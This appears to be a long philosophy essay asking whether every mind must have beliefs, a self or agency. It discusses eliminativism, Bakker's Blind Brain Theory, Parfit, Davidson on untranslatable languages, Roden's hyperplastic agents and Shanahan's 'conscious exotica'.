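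Whether anything has beliefs is partly a question for science. In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon discussed neural networks that store everything they have learned in one set of connections. Such a network can answer correctly that dogs have fur and that fish have scales, but no separate part of it holds either fact. If human memory works this way, they argued, it contains nothing that could be the belief that dogs have fur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics replied that closer analysis can find the stored facts, and others that folk psychology does not require each belief to be a separate thing in the brain.

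Churchland's speculations about the future bear more directly on what every mind must be like. In one, engineers link people's brains by microwave. The two halves of a human brain already cooperate through about 200 million fibres. If each fibre carried only one bit a second, the connection would carry at least 400,000 times as much information as speech, which Churchland puts at under 500 bits a second. People with linked brains might play hockey or do research together without using sentences, and fill their libraries with recordings of neural activity.

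If such people are possible, there could be minds with a rich shared culture that have no beliefs in Davidson's sense and never make the commitments that Brandom requires. Brandom could reply that they must be keeping score in some other way, and Churchland doesn't describe their lives in enough detail to rule this out. But the example could count against the bounded view even if eliminativism is false and humans do have beliefs.

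### Why intentions seem to come from nowhere

If our theory of ourselves is false, we still have to explain why it seems so obviously true to us. R. Scott Bakker, a Canadian fantasy novelist who also writes philosophy, offers an explanation called the Blind Brain Theory. Bakker (2012) writes in *The Last Magic Show* that the human brain performs some 38,000 trillion operations a second, and that hardly any of this information reaches consciousness. According to the blog Conscious Entities (2012), the missing information includes nearly everything about the processing itself.

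1. An animal has to keep track of food, predators and rivals, so its brain gathers detailed information about its surroundings.
2. The brain gathers very little information about itself. It is more complicated than anything else the animal deals with, and animals can survive without knowing how their brains work.
3. Nothing signals that this information is missing. In the same way, we don't see a black border where our field of vision ends.
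4. So when people reflect on themselves, they treat the little information they have as if it were complete.

Suppose a woman decides to stand up. She is aware of her decision but not of the brain events that caused it, and she has no sense that it had a cause. The decision therefore seems to start with her. Bakker explains the sense of being a single, lasting self in a similar way. Her brain changes constantly, but she notices too little of this through reflection to detect the differences, just as a lamp that flickers fast enough looks steady. The essay's title refers to conjuring, where a coin seems to vanish because the audience didn't see where it went.

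Bakker (2017), in *From Scripture to Fantasy*, cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as evidence that we know little about our own minds. When patients look back on a painful medical procedure, their ratings depend on how bad the pain was at its worst and at the end, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. Bakker suggests that our ancestors did well enough without accurately remembering the duration of pain. He asks why reflection, which he thinks is "blind to its own blindness", should be any better at discovering what a mind is.

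The example is less damaging to introspection than it looks, because Kahneman and his colleagues used one kind of report about experience to correct another. They could tell that the patients' memories were misleading because the patients had also rated their pain every minute while it was happening.

*Eliminativism and Reading One's Own Mind* (Parent, 2022) discusses a better example for Bakker's purposes, a 2008 experiment that the American philosopher Alex Rosenberg cites to argue against trusting introspection. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to press one of two buttons whenever they felt like it. Several seconds before people were aware of deciding, activity in certain brain areas predicted which button they would press. The predictions were only about 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, but they suggest that our decisions have causes we don't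 notice.

This doesn't show that there are no decisions. Most people don't know how their stomachs digest bread, but they are still right that their stomachs digest it. If an intention is just a state that guides what someone does, the woman's intention to stand up is still an intention even if it has a long history in her brain. Bakker's theory is a greater threat to Steward's view that agents settle matters that were open until then. If Bakker is right, it would seem to us that we settled such matters whether or not we did.

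Bakker extends the theory to aboutness. When the woman thinks of a tree outside, she is aware of the tree but not of the chain of causes that connects it to her brain, so her thought seems magically connected to the tree. Here too, a hidden mechanism need not mean that aboutness is unreal. The chain of causes might be part of what makes her thought a thought about the tree.

### Testing the inference

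Let F be some feature that every mind supposedly needs, such as a self or agency. The argument from eliminativism starts from two claims:

1. Everything that has a mind has F: ∀x(Mx → Fx)
2. Nothing has F: ¬∃xFx

Together they imply that nothing has a mind, ¬∃xMx. They don't contradict each other, so an eliminativist who establishes the second claim has not yet refuted the first. If there really were no minds, it would be true that every mind has F, but only in the way that it is true that every unicorn in Paris plays chess. To refute the first claim, the eliminativist needs to add a third:

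3. Humans have minds.

If humans have minds and nothing has F, then not every mind has F. Nor is F *necessary* for a mind, because minds without F exist and are therefore possible. But someone who is sure that humans have minds and that every mind has F can just as validly conclude that humans have F. It can't all be true that humans have minds, that every mind has F, and that nothing has F, but we can't tell by logic alone which claim to reject.

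The third claim is harder to use than it looks, because anyone who says that humans have minds without F must be able to say what a mind is without mentioning F. The same problem arises with witches. People once thought that every witch had magic powers. Historians who deny that anyone has such powers conclude that there were no witches, not that witches lacked magic powers. A historian could insist that there were witches at Salem in 1692, but only by using "witch" to mean the people the court convicted.

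But "mind" may be more like "atom" than "witch". "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and many chemists thought atoms were indivisible. When physicists split some, they did not conclude that there were no atoms. They had been using the word for the things that combine to form water and salt, and these turned out to have parts. If we use "mind" for whatever in people perceives, remembers and solves problems, we could discover that it lacks a feature we thought essential.

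The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly contrasts demons, which no modern theory of mental illness includes, with light, which physicists identified with electromagnetic radiation. Stich, once a leading eliminativist, came to doubt that any principle determines how wrong a theory must be before we say that the things it describes don't exist. Pernu's loose list of the marks of the mental supports the comparison with atoms. If humans lacked one of the marks, they would still have others, and it would be odd to say that they had no minds.

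An eliminativist also has to show that *nothing* has F, and some arguments called eliminativist don't try to. *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* distinguishes real elimination from the claim that a category is of no use to science. Botanists have no use for the category of weeds, which groups unrelated plants that gardeners dislike, but weeds still exist. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that "emotion" covers several different kinds of state, and that psychologists should drop the category. Even if "belief" also covers several different kinds of state, people still have beliefs, and the claim that every mind needs them is unaffected.

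Metzinger and Bakker deny that there is a self, in the sense of a lasting inner thing that owns our experiences and starts our actions. We can say what a mind is without mentioning a self, for instance by pointing to pain, memory and thought. Humans have these, so if Metzinger and Bakker are right, not every mind contains a self.

But few philosophers in the present debate make that claim. Zahavi's minimal self is only the sense in which a toothache appears to the person who has it, and a toothache can appear to someone who contains no lasting inner thing. An eliminativist who also rejected the minimal self would have to deny something about experience, as the British philosopher Keith Frankish does. His "illusionism" holds that introspection misrepresents brain states as having a felt quality that nothing really has. If he is right, nobody has phenomenal consciousness or, on Zahavi's account,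 a minimal self.

Humans would still have minds if thinking about the world is enough to have one. Galen Strawson would disagree, but he would reject illusionism first. Eliminativists about the self don't deny that people have a self-concept, just as someone who denies that there are ghosts can admit that children have the idea of a ghost.

**Agency.** If Churchland is right, nobody acts on beliefs and desires. People could still have intentional agency, because it requires only states that represent how things are and states that set goals. Beliefs and desires are the familiar examples. In one of the futures Churchland imagines, a theory describes brain states as "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, and our sentences are flat projections of them. If some of these solids carried information about trains and others steered people towards them, the man running for the 8:15 would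 still be an intentional agent, though not of the kind that folk psychology describes.

Rosenberg goes further and denies that any brain state is about anything. On his view, there is no intentional agency. Brentano's test requires a mind to have states that are about something, so by that test there are no minds either. But Parent reports that Rosenberg accepts that we have experiences. Rosenberg could therefore say that having a mind means having experiences, and that human minds show that a mind needs no intentional agency. A woman with a toothache would then have a mind, even though nothing in it would be about her tooth or anything else.

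Neither philosopher's arguments affect minimal agency. People eat, heal and move out of the sun, whatever neuroscientists discover about belief. Churchland's arguments therefore don't count against an enactive theorist's claim that every mind must regulate its exchanges with its surroundings.

### Persons as useful fictions

Parfit's view of persons is reductionist, not eliminativist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares a person to a club. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start meeting again under the same name and rules. If the rules don't settle whether they have revived the old club or started a new one, there is nothing more to find out, though the members may decide to call it the same club.

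Parfit thought that a question about personal identity could stay undecided even when we know all the facts. In his example, a machine records the state of every cell in a man's body, destroys the body, and builds an exact copy on Mars. Once we know that the copy has the man's memories and character but none of his old cells, he thought, we know everything, even if we haven't decided whether to call the copy the same man.

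Persons exist, just as clubs do, so a reductionist can't refute the claim that every mind belongs to a person by denying that persons exist. But the claim requires less than it seemed to, because being a person consists in having mental and physical events that are connected in certain ways. In a 1999 essay, Parfit also argued that there could be intelligent beings with no concept of a person. They would talk about connected series of thoughts and experiences where we talk about people, and he thought their description of the world need not be worse than ours. P. F. Strawson had argued that we can pick out a particular pain only as the pain of a particular person. Parfit's beings could perhaps pick it out instead as the pain that depends on a particular brain.

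Mark Siderits, an American philosopher, finds a similar view in early Buddhist philosophy. In one of its best-known texts, a monk called Nagasena asks King Milinda whether his chariot is its axle, its wheels or its pole, or something apart from its parts. The king says no each time, and agrees that "chariot" is a convenient name for the parts when they are together. Nagasena says the same about his own name. As Siderits explains in *Personal Identity and Buddhist Philosophy* (2003), it is "ultimately" true that there are no persons, only brief physical and mental events, but "conventionally" true that there are persons, because it is useful to group the events into persons. For example, a boy has a reason to brush his teeth if he thinks of the old man he will become as himself.

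This account explains action without a further agent. Vasubandhu, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, traced an action from memory to desire, then to thought, effort, and the movement of the body. He then asked what was left for a self to do. The standard theory of action also explains what people do by the mental states that cause it. Korsgaard would object, as she did to Hume, that this leaves out the person who acts. A reductionist can reply that an army wins a battle when its soldiers do certain things together, and that we don't need to look for anything else that won it.

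If persons are convenient groupings, the claim that every mind belongs to a person is partly a matter of convenience too. A vet would probably find it easier to count an octopus as one subject than to count each arm separately. But whether there is any pain does not depend on how we count subjects. So conditions about how many subjects there are, or how long they last, may depend partly on convention, while conditions about experience or self-regulation do not.

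A conventional condition can still be strict. Nothing without wheels counts as a chariot, but this doesn't help us predict how the inhabitants of another planet travel. In the same way, we would learn little about minds elsewhere from a rule that every mind belongs to a person if other beings had no use for that rule. On Siderits's reading, the idea of a person is useful because a series of events that includes the thought "this is all me" tends to contain less suffering. That usefulness depends on the creature, and the idea might cause problems for beings that often split in two or merged with each other.

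### Can anyone assert that there are no beliefs?

The British philosopher Alfred North Whitehead joked that scientists whose purpose was to prove that they had no purposes would be interesting to study. The Footnotes2Plato blog post *Unnecessary Mechanism* (2013) directs the remark at Bakker, who thinks that norms are part of the brain's mistaken picture of itself. In *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg counts the suspicion that eliminativism is paradoxical among the main reasons philosophers resist it.

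Lynne Rudder Baker, an American philosopher, was one of those who argued in the 1980s that eliminativism refutes itself. In a common version of the argument, nobody can assert something without believing it. An eliminativist who asserts that there are no beliefs must therefore believe it, so there is at least one belief.

Churchland replies that we can avoid this result by giving up the first step, which belongs to the theory he is attacking. He borrows a comparison from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that a vital spirit distinguished the living from the dead. If someone denied this, an opponent would have replied that he then had no vital spirit, so he must be dead and his words meaningless. This reply assumes that only a vital spirit could make a person alive, which is what he was denying.

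The comparison is logically fair. But biologists eventually explained how a body can be alive without a vital spirit, while no eliminativist has explained in similar detail what someone is doing when she asserts a sentence, if not expressing a belief.

In 1990, Paul Boghossian extended the charge from beliefs to language, arguing that the usual reasons for denying that thoughts have content apply to sentences too. If no sentence has any content, then "There are no beliefs" is not true, and neither is anything else an eliminativist might say. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that Boghossian assumes sentences get their meaning from the conditions in which they would be true, a theory many eliminativists would reject. They conceded that it would be hard to construct another theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought this difficulty made eliminativism implausible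 but not incoherent.

Parent, who is undecided about eliminativism, offers part of what an alternative would need. Instead of saying that someone believes a sentence, Parent says that the person "upholds" it, meaning that they are disposed to utter it under Normal conditions. These are the conditions that explain why people keep using the sentence. For example, people keep saying "A cat is on the mat" because it lets their listeners infer that a cat is on the mat, much as a thermometer lets them infer the temperature. A liar or an actor who says it is not speaking under Normal conditions. On this account, inference just means turning some strings of symbols into others, as a computer does, and calling a sentence true is just another way of affirming it.

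On Parent's account, an eliminativist can state her view without contradicting herself, but it is less clear that she can argue for it. Someone who argues expects her listeners to treat some inferences as *better* than others, and a description of how people turn one string into another does not establish which are better. Churchland expects neuroscientists to find new standards for judging how well a brain works, to replace the ones we apply to beliefs. Such standards could show that people who accept eliminativism predict one another more accurately. But that is a reason to accept eliminativism only for someone who wants to predict people accurately, and wanting is one of the states Churchland hopes to eliminate, so he would need a replacement for it too.

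Eliminativists also have to answer Descartes. If a woman doubts whether she is doubting, then she is doubting, so it seems she can be certain that she is doubting. Parent replies that this shows only that nobody can rationally doubt that she herself is doubting, which would also be true if nobody ever doubted anything.

Descartes might still say that it *appears* to him that he is sitting by the fire. An appearance of a fire is about a fire, so if there are appearances, some mental states have content. Rosenberg can grant that Descartes has experiences of warmth and flickering colour but deny that they are about anything. On this view, they merely cause him to say "It appears to me that I am sitting by the fire", and what he says is false. Parent suggests that people learn to talk this way largely because they have already learned when to say "I am sitting by the fire", and that artificial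 neural networks offer a model of how such learning works. This account is very hard to believe but not contradictory.

Suppose, though, that Baker is right, and nobody can assert anything without believing it. Then anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs is wrong, so nobody could use the absence of beliefs to prove that minds can exist without them. But this wouldn't show that every mind has beliefs, because the ice creature and a newborn baby have never asserted anything.

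### Would aliens make the same mistakes?

In *On Alien Philosophy* (2017), Bakker considers what intelligent aliens would think about themselves. He assumes that they evolved as we did and that their brains, like ours, are far too complicated to track their own workings. They would need quick ways to predict one another without knowing what goes on inside anyone's head. One alien might predict that another will come back for hidden food by supposing that it *wants* the food and *remembers* where it is.

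Shortcuts like these would serve the aliens well in daily life, but eventually some of them would ask what wanting and remembering really are. They would have too little information to answer, and no sign that they lacked it. Bakker predicts that they would be as puzzled by themselves as we are, and would struggle to reconcile what their scientists discovered about their brains with what seemed obvious about their minds.

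If he is right, explorers might visit a hundred planets and find a thinker like Descartes on most of them. The limitation we shared with these aliens could explain our agreement, so the agreement would not establish the bounded view, though a defender of that view would naturally take it as confirmation. Similarly, the inhabitants of any rotating planet are likely to think at first that their sun goes round them, but their agreement would not make this true.

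The defender could answer that the aliens might agree with us because we had all noticed the same truth. Agreement alone would not show which explanation was right. We would have to find out whether the aliens were convinced they had selves because they did have them, or would have been convinced even if they didn't.

On Bakker's view, the aliens would have a self-concept in common, the idea of a lasting inner self, but they would not have such a self, because nobody does. Selfhood in this sense could be widespread without being necessary, like eyes, which evolved many times on Earth because they are useful but which many animals lack.

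Bakker's prediction is plausible for creatures that are similar enough to us, but it is hard to say how similar they would have to be, because we know of only one species that does philosophy. An octopus presumably knows very little about its own nerve cells, and nobody has shown that this gives it the idea of a self. Perhaps a lack of information produces that idea only in animals that also talk about one another or have to justify what they do. By contrast, a being that could observe its own workings in detail might never make our mistakes. Roden argues in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* that a hyperplastic agent could not use beliefs and desires to predict itself.

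Roden and Bakker agree that reflecting on our own experience is a poor way to find out what every mind must be like. They seem to differ over how much of agency would remain if we stopped relying on such reflection. Roden's functional autonomy depends on how a system maintains itself and deals with others, not on how things seem to it, so people could have it even if they were wrong about all their intentions. Bakker regards people as complicated mechanisms and suspects that talk of goals is a shortcut. He could say the same about the "functions" and "values" in Roden's account. Roden could reply that a shortcut may still pick out something real, such as clover's dependence on the bees that pollinate it.

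The ice creature may not have our illusions, though Bakker's theory might lead us to expect them, since the creature has a brain of some kind and probably knows little about how that brain works. It has always lived alone and has never had to guess what another creature wanted, so it may never have acquired the shortcuts that, on Bakker's account, lead people to think of themselves as selves.

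## Could there be agents that no human could recognise?

The biologists on the ice moon could easily see that the creature was doing something. But another world might contain a thing that acts, and perhaps thinks, even though its behaviour would look like weather to every human observer. If that is possible, we can't find out what all agents are like by asking what we would count as one.

Davidson thought that nobody could make sense of the idea of a thinker we could never interpret. If he was right, we can know in advance that we could in principle understand any thinker.

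### Languages that nobody could translate

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) discusses the popular idea that different peoples, or scientists of different periods, organise the world with such different concepts that one group's beliefs have no counterpart in the other's thought. Davidson calls such a system of concepts a "conceptual scheme" and proposes to study schemes through languages. Two people share a scheme if someone could translate one's language into the other's. Since Davidson also thinks that nobody can think without a language, a wholly alien mind would be one whose language we could not translate at all.

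A very short argument against minds that no human could recognise is that any evidence that we could never interpret certain noises would also be evidence that the noises were not speech. Davidson accepts the conclusion, but he thinks this argument does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language.

Davidson also considers an attempt to reach an untranslatable language by small steps. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian is too different from English for us to translate. Davidson asks how we know that the Saturnians are *translating*. They may tell us so, but if the results make no sense to us, we should wonder whether we have understood their word for "translate".

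In his main argument, Davidson asks what could make something a language, apart from our being able to translate it. One answer is that a language organises the world or our experience. But only something with separate parts can be organised, as a closet can because it contains shoes and shirts. If an alien language sorts things we can also pick out, we can probably translate a good deal of it. Another answer is that a language lets its speakers form theories that fit the evidence. Davidson argues that a theory fitting all possible evidence would be true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

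He doubts that we understand truth apart from translation. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski proposed that a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must imply a statement of a certain form for every sentence in it. For one German sentence, the statement would be:

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence into English. We could not write any such statement for a language we could never translate, so Davidson concludes that we have no idea what it would be for its sentences to be true.

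Davidson finds no example of a radically different conceptual scheme in languages that we can partly translate either. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but a yawl's smaller mast is further back.) If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably just uses the word differently from you. You can work this out because you assume that he agrees with you about nearly everything else, for instance that there is a boat and it is on the water. Davidson calls this assumption "charity" and thinks interpretation is impossible without it. If a translation made someone wrong about almost everything, we would have no reason to trust it. We could therefore never be in a position to judge that other people's beliefs or concepts were radically different from ours.

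This last conclusion concerns only what we could judge, so there might still be radically different thinkers whom we could not identify. The argument about truth is meant to rule them out, but Tarski's test applies only to theories of truth for languages we can translate, so it doesn't show that we have no wider idea of truth. Someone who can't follow a physics paper can still understand the claim that the paper is true. Davidson could reply that other people can follow the paper and explain it, so we should also ask what would happen if nobody could.

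### People who never get past nine

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel accuses Davidson of a kind of idealism, the view that reality depends on minds. According to *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Nagel is attacking the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, there could be someone like us who conceives that it exists. "Like us" means having mental abilities neither much better nor much worse than Nagel's own. As Thomas explains in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel thinks that such views wrongly limit reality to what minds like ours could conceive.

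According to T. R. Edward, Nagel's argument uses people with a permanent mental age of nine, whom he does not count as "us". In a world where everyone was like this, people could talk, trade and wonder about the stars, but none of them could ever understand the general theory of relativity. One of them might suggest that there may be truths about the stars that nobody like them could grasp. Another might reply that this is nonsense, because they understand truth only for sentences that they can put into their own words. The second speaker would be reasoning as Davidson does, and would reach a false conclusion. We could be in the same position, since there could be beings who understand things that we never will.

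Nagel's example is a good reply to the view that everything real must be conceivable by human beings, but less clearly a reply to Davidson's claim about thinkers. The permanent nine-year-olds could not follow Einstein's lectures, but they would understand him when he asked for the salt, and they would know he was a person with thoughts. Davidson can admit that some truths are beyond us and still deny that there could be a thinker *none* of whose thoughts we could understand.

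But we can extend the example. Suppose that some beings are as far above us as we are above the nine-year-olds, that others are as far above them, and so on. Neighbours on this scale can always understand some of what they say to each other, but the beings at the top may have nothing to say that we could understand. Davidson would ask, as he did about Plutonian, how we could tell that they were thinking. We might be unable to tell, but the beings just below them could.

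Davidson mentions in passing that he will neglect "possible asymmetries", which is a serious omission. In Nagel's example, an adult can understand everything a nine-year-old says, but not the reverse. If understanding can run in only one direction, a thinker could be intelligible to its equals but look to us like a mindless process, such as weather. The example gives us no reason to believe that such thinkers exist, but it makes it hard to see what is incoherent about them.

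### The agent that can change anything about itself

Roden's example of an agent beyond our understanding is the hyperplastic agent, which he defines as one that can make changes as fine as it likes to any part of its structure without losing its agency or its ability to make more changes. Such an agent need not be cleverer than we are. Roden got the idea from a 2008 essay by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro about the goals that intelligent robots would have.

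Suppose that the taste of milk brings back unpleasant memories. A human might need hours of therapy to stop this. A hyperplastic agent would find and cut the pathways that connect milk with those memories in its brain, or whatever it has instead of a brain.

Roden uses Davidson's own theory of how minds are related to bodies to show that we could not interpret such an agent. In Roden's example, seeing blood in the kitchen causes Helen to believe that Justin has been murdered. Davidson thinks that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them. But he thinks there are no strict laws about beliefs, because we decide what people believe by trying to make everything they say and do seem reasonable, which physicists don't have to do with electrons. We may always have to revise our conclusions. If Helen calls upstairs to ask Justin whether he wants some tea, for example, we may conclude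 that she never believed he was dead. Davidson's solution is that Helen's belief is also an event in her brain, and that the strict law describes this event only in physical terms.

Roden's argument then goes roughly as follows.

1. Every mental event is a physical event, but no strict laws connect physical descriptions with mental ones.
2. A hyperplastic agent can alter any of its physical states. So whatever it believes, there is some change it could make that would end the belief.
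3. It does not make changes at random. It has what Roden calls an "Agenda", which includes staying alive, remaining hyperplastic and whatever else it is aiming at.
4. If the Agenda were about the agent's future beliefs and desires, the agent would need to work out how each physical change would affect them.
5. It can't do this reliably, because there are no laws to use, and because rules that held in the past may fail once it has changed its structure.
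6. So its Agenda must be about states that it can infer from physical facts.
7. It can't predict itself from its present beliefs either. You can assume that you will go on believing that Lima is the capital of Peru unless you come across evidence that it isn't. A hyperplastic agent can't assume this, because its next change to itself might remove the belief.
8. Other hyperplastic agents, and human observers, would have the same difficulty. Folk psychology would therefore be useless for understanding hyperplastic agents.

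### Would folk psychology really fail?

Step 5 needs more than the absence of strict laws. Davidson accepted rough generalisations about how bodily events affect the mind, and people rely on them constantly. An anaesthetist can usually put a patient to sleep without a strict law connecting the dose with unconsciousness. Roden replies that such generalisations work only for creatures whose basic design stays much the same.

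That is a good reply if the agent is constantly rebuilding itself. But a hyperplastic agent only has to be *able* to change any part of itself, and it might rarely do so. A woman who is free to sell her house tomorrow can still tell her friends where she will be living next week. Similarly, an agent that changed one pathway and then watched the results for a month could learn a good deal about the effects of such changes.

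The agent could also experiment. Roden accepts that an agent's mental life depends on its physical state. So a hyperplastic agent could record its present state, change its response to milk, and set a timer to restore the old state an hour later. It could spend the hour writing down what it thought about milk, then read the notes after the old state was restored. It would have to interpret the notes as we interpret one another's, without any law that connects brain states with beliefs. This method would be slow, and an hour might be too short to reveal every effect, but it would give the agent some evidence about how it would think after the change.

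Roden's milk example seems to need rough generalisations. To disconnect the right pathways, the agent must know which ones are involved when it remembers milk, and it presumably learned this by observing its brain on earlier occasions. If such observations were worthless, it could not do what Roden describes. Roden could say that the agent would be able to find the pathways but not to foresee every side effect, such as that it might also forget the friend who used to pour the milk. But a brain surgeon faces similar risks and can still make useful predictions about her patients.

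**Stable goals.** In the essay that inspired Roden, Omohundro argued that most systems with goals would try to protect those goals from change. Someone who loves books would not want a treatment that made him enjoy burning them, because it would endanger his books. So a hyperplastic agent would usually have a reason not to change its own goals, and this would make it easier to predict. Roden can answer that the agent would not know which physical changes threatened its goals, but it could be cautious without knowing exactly. People avoid drugs that they think might alter their personalities, although they have little idea how the drugs work. If the agent's goals depended on nearly every part of its brain, the same caution would give it a reason to change very little of itself.

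It is natural to describe an agent with an Agenda as wanting something, and Roden himself describes the hyperplastic agent as disliking its memories and wishing to alter itself in some ways and not others. He concludes that the Agenda can't be *about* beliefs and desires, but having an Agenda could still be a way of desiring. A man who wants lower blood pressure, for example, has a desire about a physical state. If the hyperplastic agent has states that represent its own structure and other states that set targets for it, and acts on both, then it has intentional agency.

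Roden could avoid this conclusion by saying that the Agenda guides the agent without representing anything, as a bacterium's chemistry guides its swimming. That is hard to believe of an agent that plans detailed alterations to its own brain. He could also say that attributing desires to the agent would not help us for long, because the rest of its Agenda might change at any time. But Roden assumes that it will keep avoiding death and protecting its power to change itself, so we could expect it to look for energy, repair damage and resist being locked into one form. We would know little about the agent, but we often know even less when we begin to study an unfamiliar animal.

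A hyperplastic agent might have beliefs even if nobody could use them to predict its behaviour. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing so erratically that nobody can predict its position a minute from now, but it will still have a position. Roden claims only that folk psychology would be "instrumentally" eliminated, meaning that hyperplastic agents would have no use for it, whereas Churchland claims that folk psychology is false.

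An interpretationist would draw the stronger conclusion that a hyperplastic agent has no beliefs if no interpreter could explain it well by attributing them. On this view, having beliefs consists in being well explained in that way. Davidson could therefore accept Roden's argument and conclude that hyperplastic agents would not be thinkers. Someone who identifies beliefs with internal states that represent the world could instead say that the agent has beliefs nobody can track.

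The argument also assumes that anti-reductionism is true. If the agent could use laws to calculate its beliefs from its physical structure, it could check each change in advance. Roden openly makes this assumption and calls it modest in his 2018 article, but he needs a fairly strong version, in which mental states cannot be *inferred* from physical facts. Many anti-reductionists claim less than that. For example, the things that have served as money, including shells, coins and computer records, have no physical property in common. But someone who knew every physical fact about a market, including how people behaved there, could probably work out which objects were money. The same might be true of beliefs.

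Roden's argument is therefore most convincing for an agent that changes itself deeply and often, and whose mental life can't be inferred from any amount of physical information. He says that hyperplasticity is an ideal limit and that much of it may be impossible in a world like ours. He offers the example as a warning against trusting familiar ideas of agency too far, and it works well enough for that purpose.

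### An agent that nobody could call an agent

If we nevertheless suppose that Roden's argument succeeds, we face a paradox about "radical aliens", agents so strange that nobody could interpret them. The following three claims can't all be true:

- Radical aliens are possible, and they would be agents.
- Nobody could recognise radical aliens as agents.
- If something is an agent, somebody could recognise it as one.

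Roden presents the conflict as an argument between Scylla and Charybdis, two sea monsters from Greek legend. Scylla says there could be agents we could never recognise. Charybdis replies that this is absurd, because a concept can't cover things it doesn't apply to.

Roden rejects the third claim, that every agent must be recognisable. He thinks it depends on the idea of a suitable interpreter, which nobody has explained without relying on another interpreter. We could make the claim more definite by defining an agent as whatever *we* would call an agent, given our usual practices, but we would then learn only about ourselves. Roden wants to know about a future in which there may be no human beings.

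He seems right to reject the third claim, because a concept can apply to things that nobody could recognise as examples of it. Some prime numbers are too large to write down with all the matter in the universe, and nobody will ever identify them. We can still understand the claim that they are prime, because we know what makes a number prime. In the same way, we could understand the claim that something is an unrecognisable agent if we knew what made a thing an agent. Roden's earlier account of functional autonomy would provide such a criterion. A system could maintain itself and exploit its surroundings even if no human could ever tell that it was doing so.

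### Agency without criteria

In 2018, however, Roden dropped the requirement of self-maintenance and concluded that no theory of agency could apply to all agents. On this view, the concept of an agent is "maximally indeterminate", and we can find out about posthuman agents only by making or becoming them.

This creates a problem for Roden's definition of posthumans. He defined them as things that come from the human world but now act outside it, and he required them to be agents so that ruins and discarded mobile phones would not count. A phone at the bottom of a lake has stopped serving human purposes, and without criteria for agency, it is unclear what excludes it. Roden accepts part of this consequence, saying that his theory no longer provides a principled way to tell when posthumans have appeared.

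It also undermines his answer to Charybdis. The word "prime" has a definition, so it applies even to numbers we could never identify. If "agent" has no criteria, saying that there could be agents we could never recognise tells us hardly anything about what could exist.

Many useful words lack exact definitions. People who can't define "game" still know that chess and football are games, and they can decide whether a new activity is a game by comparing it with these. We could learn to use "agent" in the same way, with people, dogs and perhaps bacteria as examples. But comparison with these examples wouldn't help us decide whether something that resembled none of them was an agent.

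Roden's essay on improvisation suggests that people can sometimes judge a new case without any rule. The pianist Herbie Hancock was sure he had played a wrong note during a performance with Miles Davis, until Davis's response made it sound right. Roden argues that Hancock could not have worked this out beforehand from any rule. Perhaps we could likewise recognise a new kind of agent after living with it, though nothing we knew earlier would have led us to expect it. But Hancock and Davis could both hear the note, and they had spent years learning to play jazz. The example makes it plausible that our idea of agency could grow in unexpected ways, but it does not support the idea of an agent that nobody could recognise even after living with it.

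A blog essay, *Note on Anthropocentrism* (2020), takes a more moderate view from the American philosopher Richard Rorty. On this view, we have to begin with our own idea of agency because it is the one we have, but we may revise any part of it as we learn more. The essay suggests that posthumans who did not fit our present idea might have their own, which would make sense of both their agency and ours and explain why we could not understand them. It also raises the question of whether we would be right to call them posthumans only if something like this were possible.

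The idea of agency could change as the idea of number has. Ancient Greek mathematicians would probably have denied that the square root of −1 was a number, since nobody can count or measure with it. Later mathematicians extended the idea to include zero, negative numbers and eventually imaginary ones, and they could give a reason for each extension. If later thinkers extended the idea of agency in a similar way, they could apply it to things we would not have recognised as agents, and their idea would still have grown out of ours.

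This is enough for the unbounded view, which denies only that we can know in advance what every agent must be like. A mathematician in ancient Athens could not have listed the conditions that all future numbers would meet, but the word "number" still had a meaning. Roden could likewise deny that we know the final constraints on the word "agent" without giving up every constraint on it.

### A white cube from the Moon

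A review of Roden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares posthumans to the bat in Nagel's 1974 essay. Nagel argued that there is something it is like to be a bat, finding its way by echoes, but that we can't know what it is like. We can still easily recognise a bat as an agent, because we can watch it chase a moth, so a mind that was completely hidden from us would be much stranger than a bat's.

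In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, Shanahan recalls that he once thought he had dealt with dualism, the idea that the mind is a private inner realm separate from the physical world. But he still worried that there could be something so different from us that we could never know, even in principle, whether it was conscious. He wrote the essay "Conscious Exotica" in 2016 to get rid of this worry, and he develops its argument in *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (Shanahan, 2024).

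The argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on private language. Suppose a man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and nothing about his body or behaviour could show anyone else that he has it. If he writes "S" again next week, nothing can settle whether it is the same sensation, because whatever seems right to him will count as right. So "S" has no real use. "Pain" does have a use, because children learn it in connection with things like grazed knees and tears, and other people can correct them.

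Shanahan infers that words about consciousness have meaning only through what is public, including bodies, brains and behaviour. He adds that we normally apply them to things that behave purposefully in a world of objects. To ask whether a strange being is conscious, we must therefore be able, at least in principle, to "engineer an encounter" with it, which means finding a way to interact with it in light of purposes we can see it has. With octopuses, this can be done by diving and watching patiently. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith followed and watched them for ten years, and was left with no real doubt that they are conscious.

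Shanahan's harder case is a featureless white cube that astronauts find on the Moon. It gives off heat in a distinctive pattern but does nothing else. Scientists discover that the processes inside it amount to a computation. After much study, they find that one part of the computation simulates a world of objects in space, and that another part controls one of those objects as if it were a body. Engineers then add their own object to the simulated world and learn to control it, so that people can meet whatever lives there. This wouldn't show that the inhabitant was conscious, but people could get to know it, much as Godfrey-Smith got to know octopuses.

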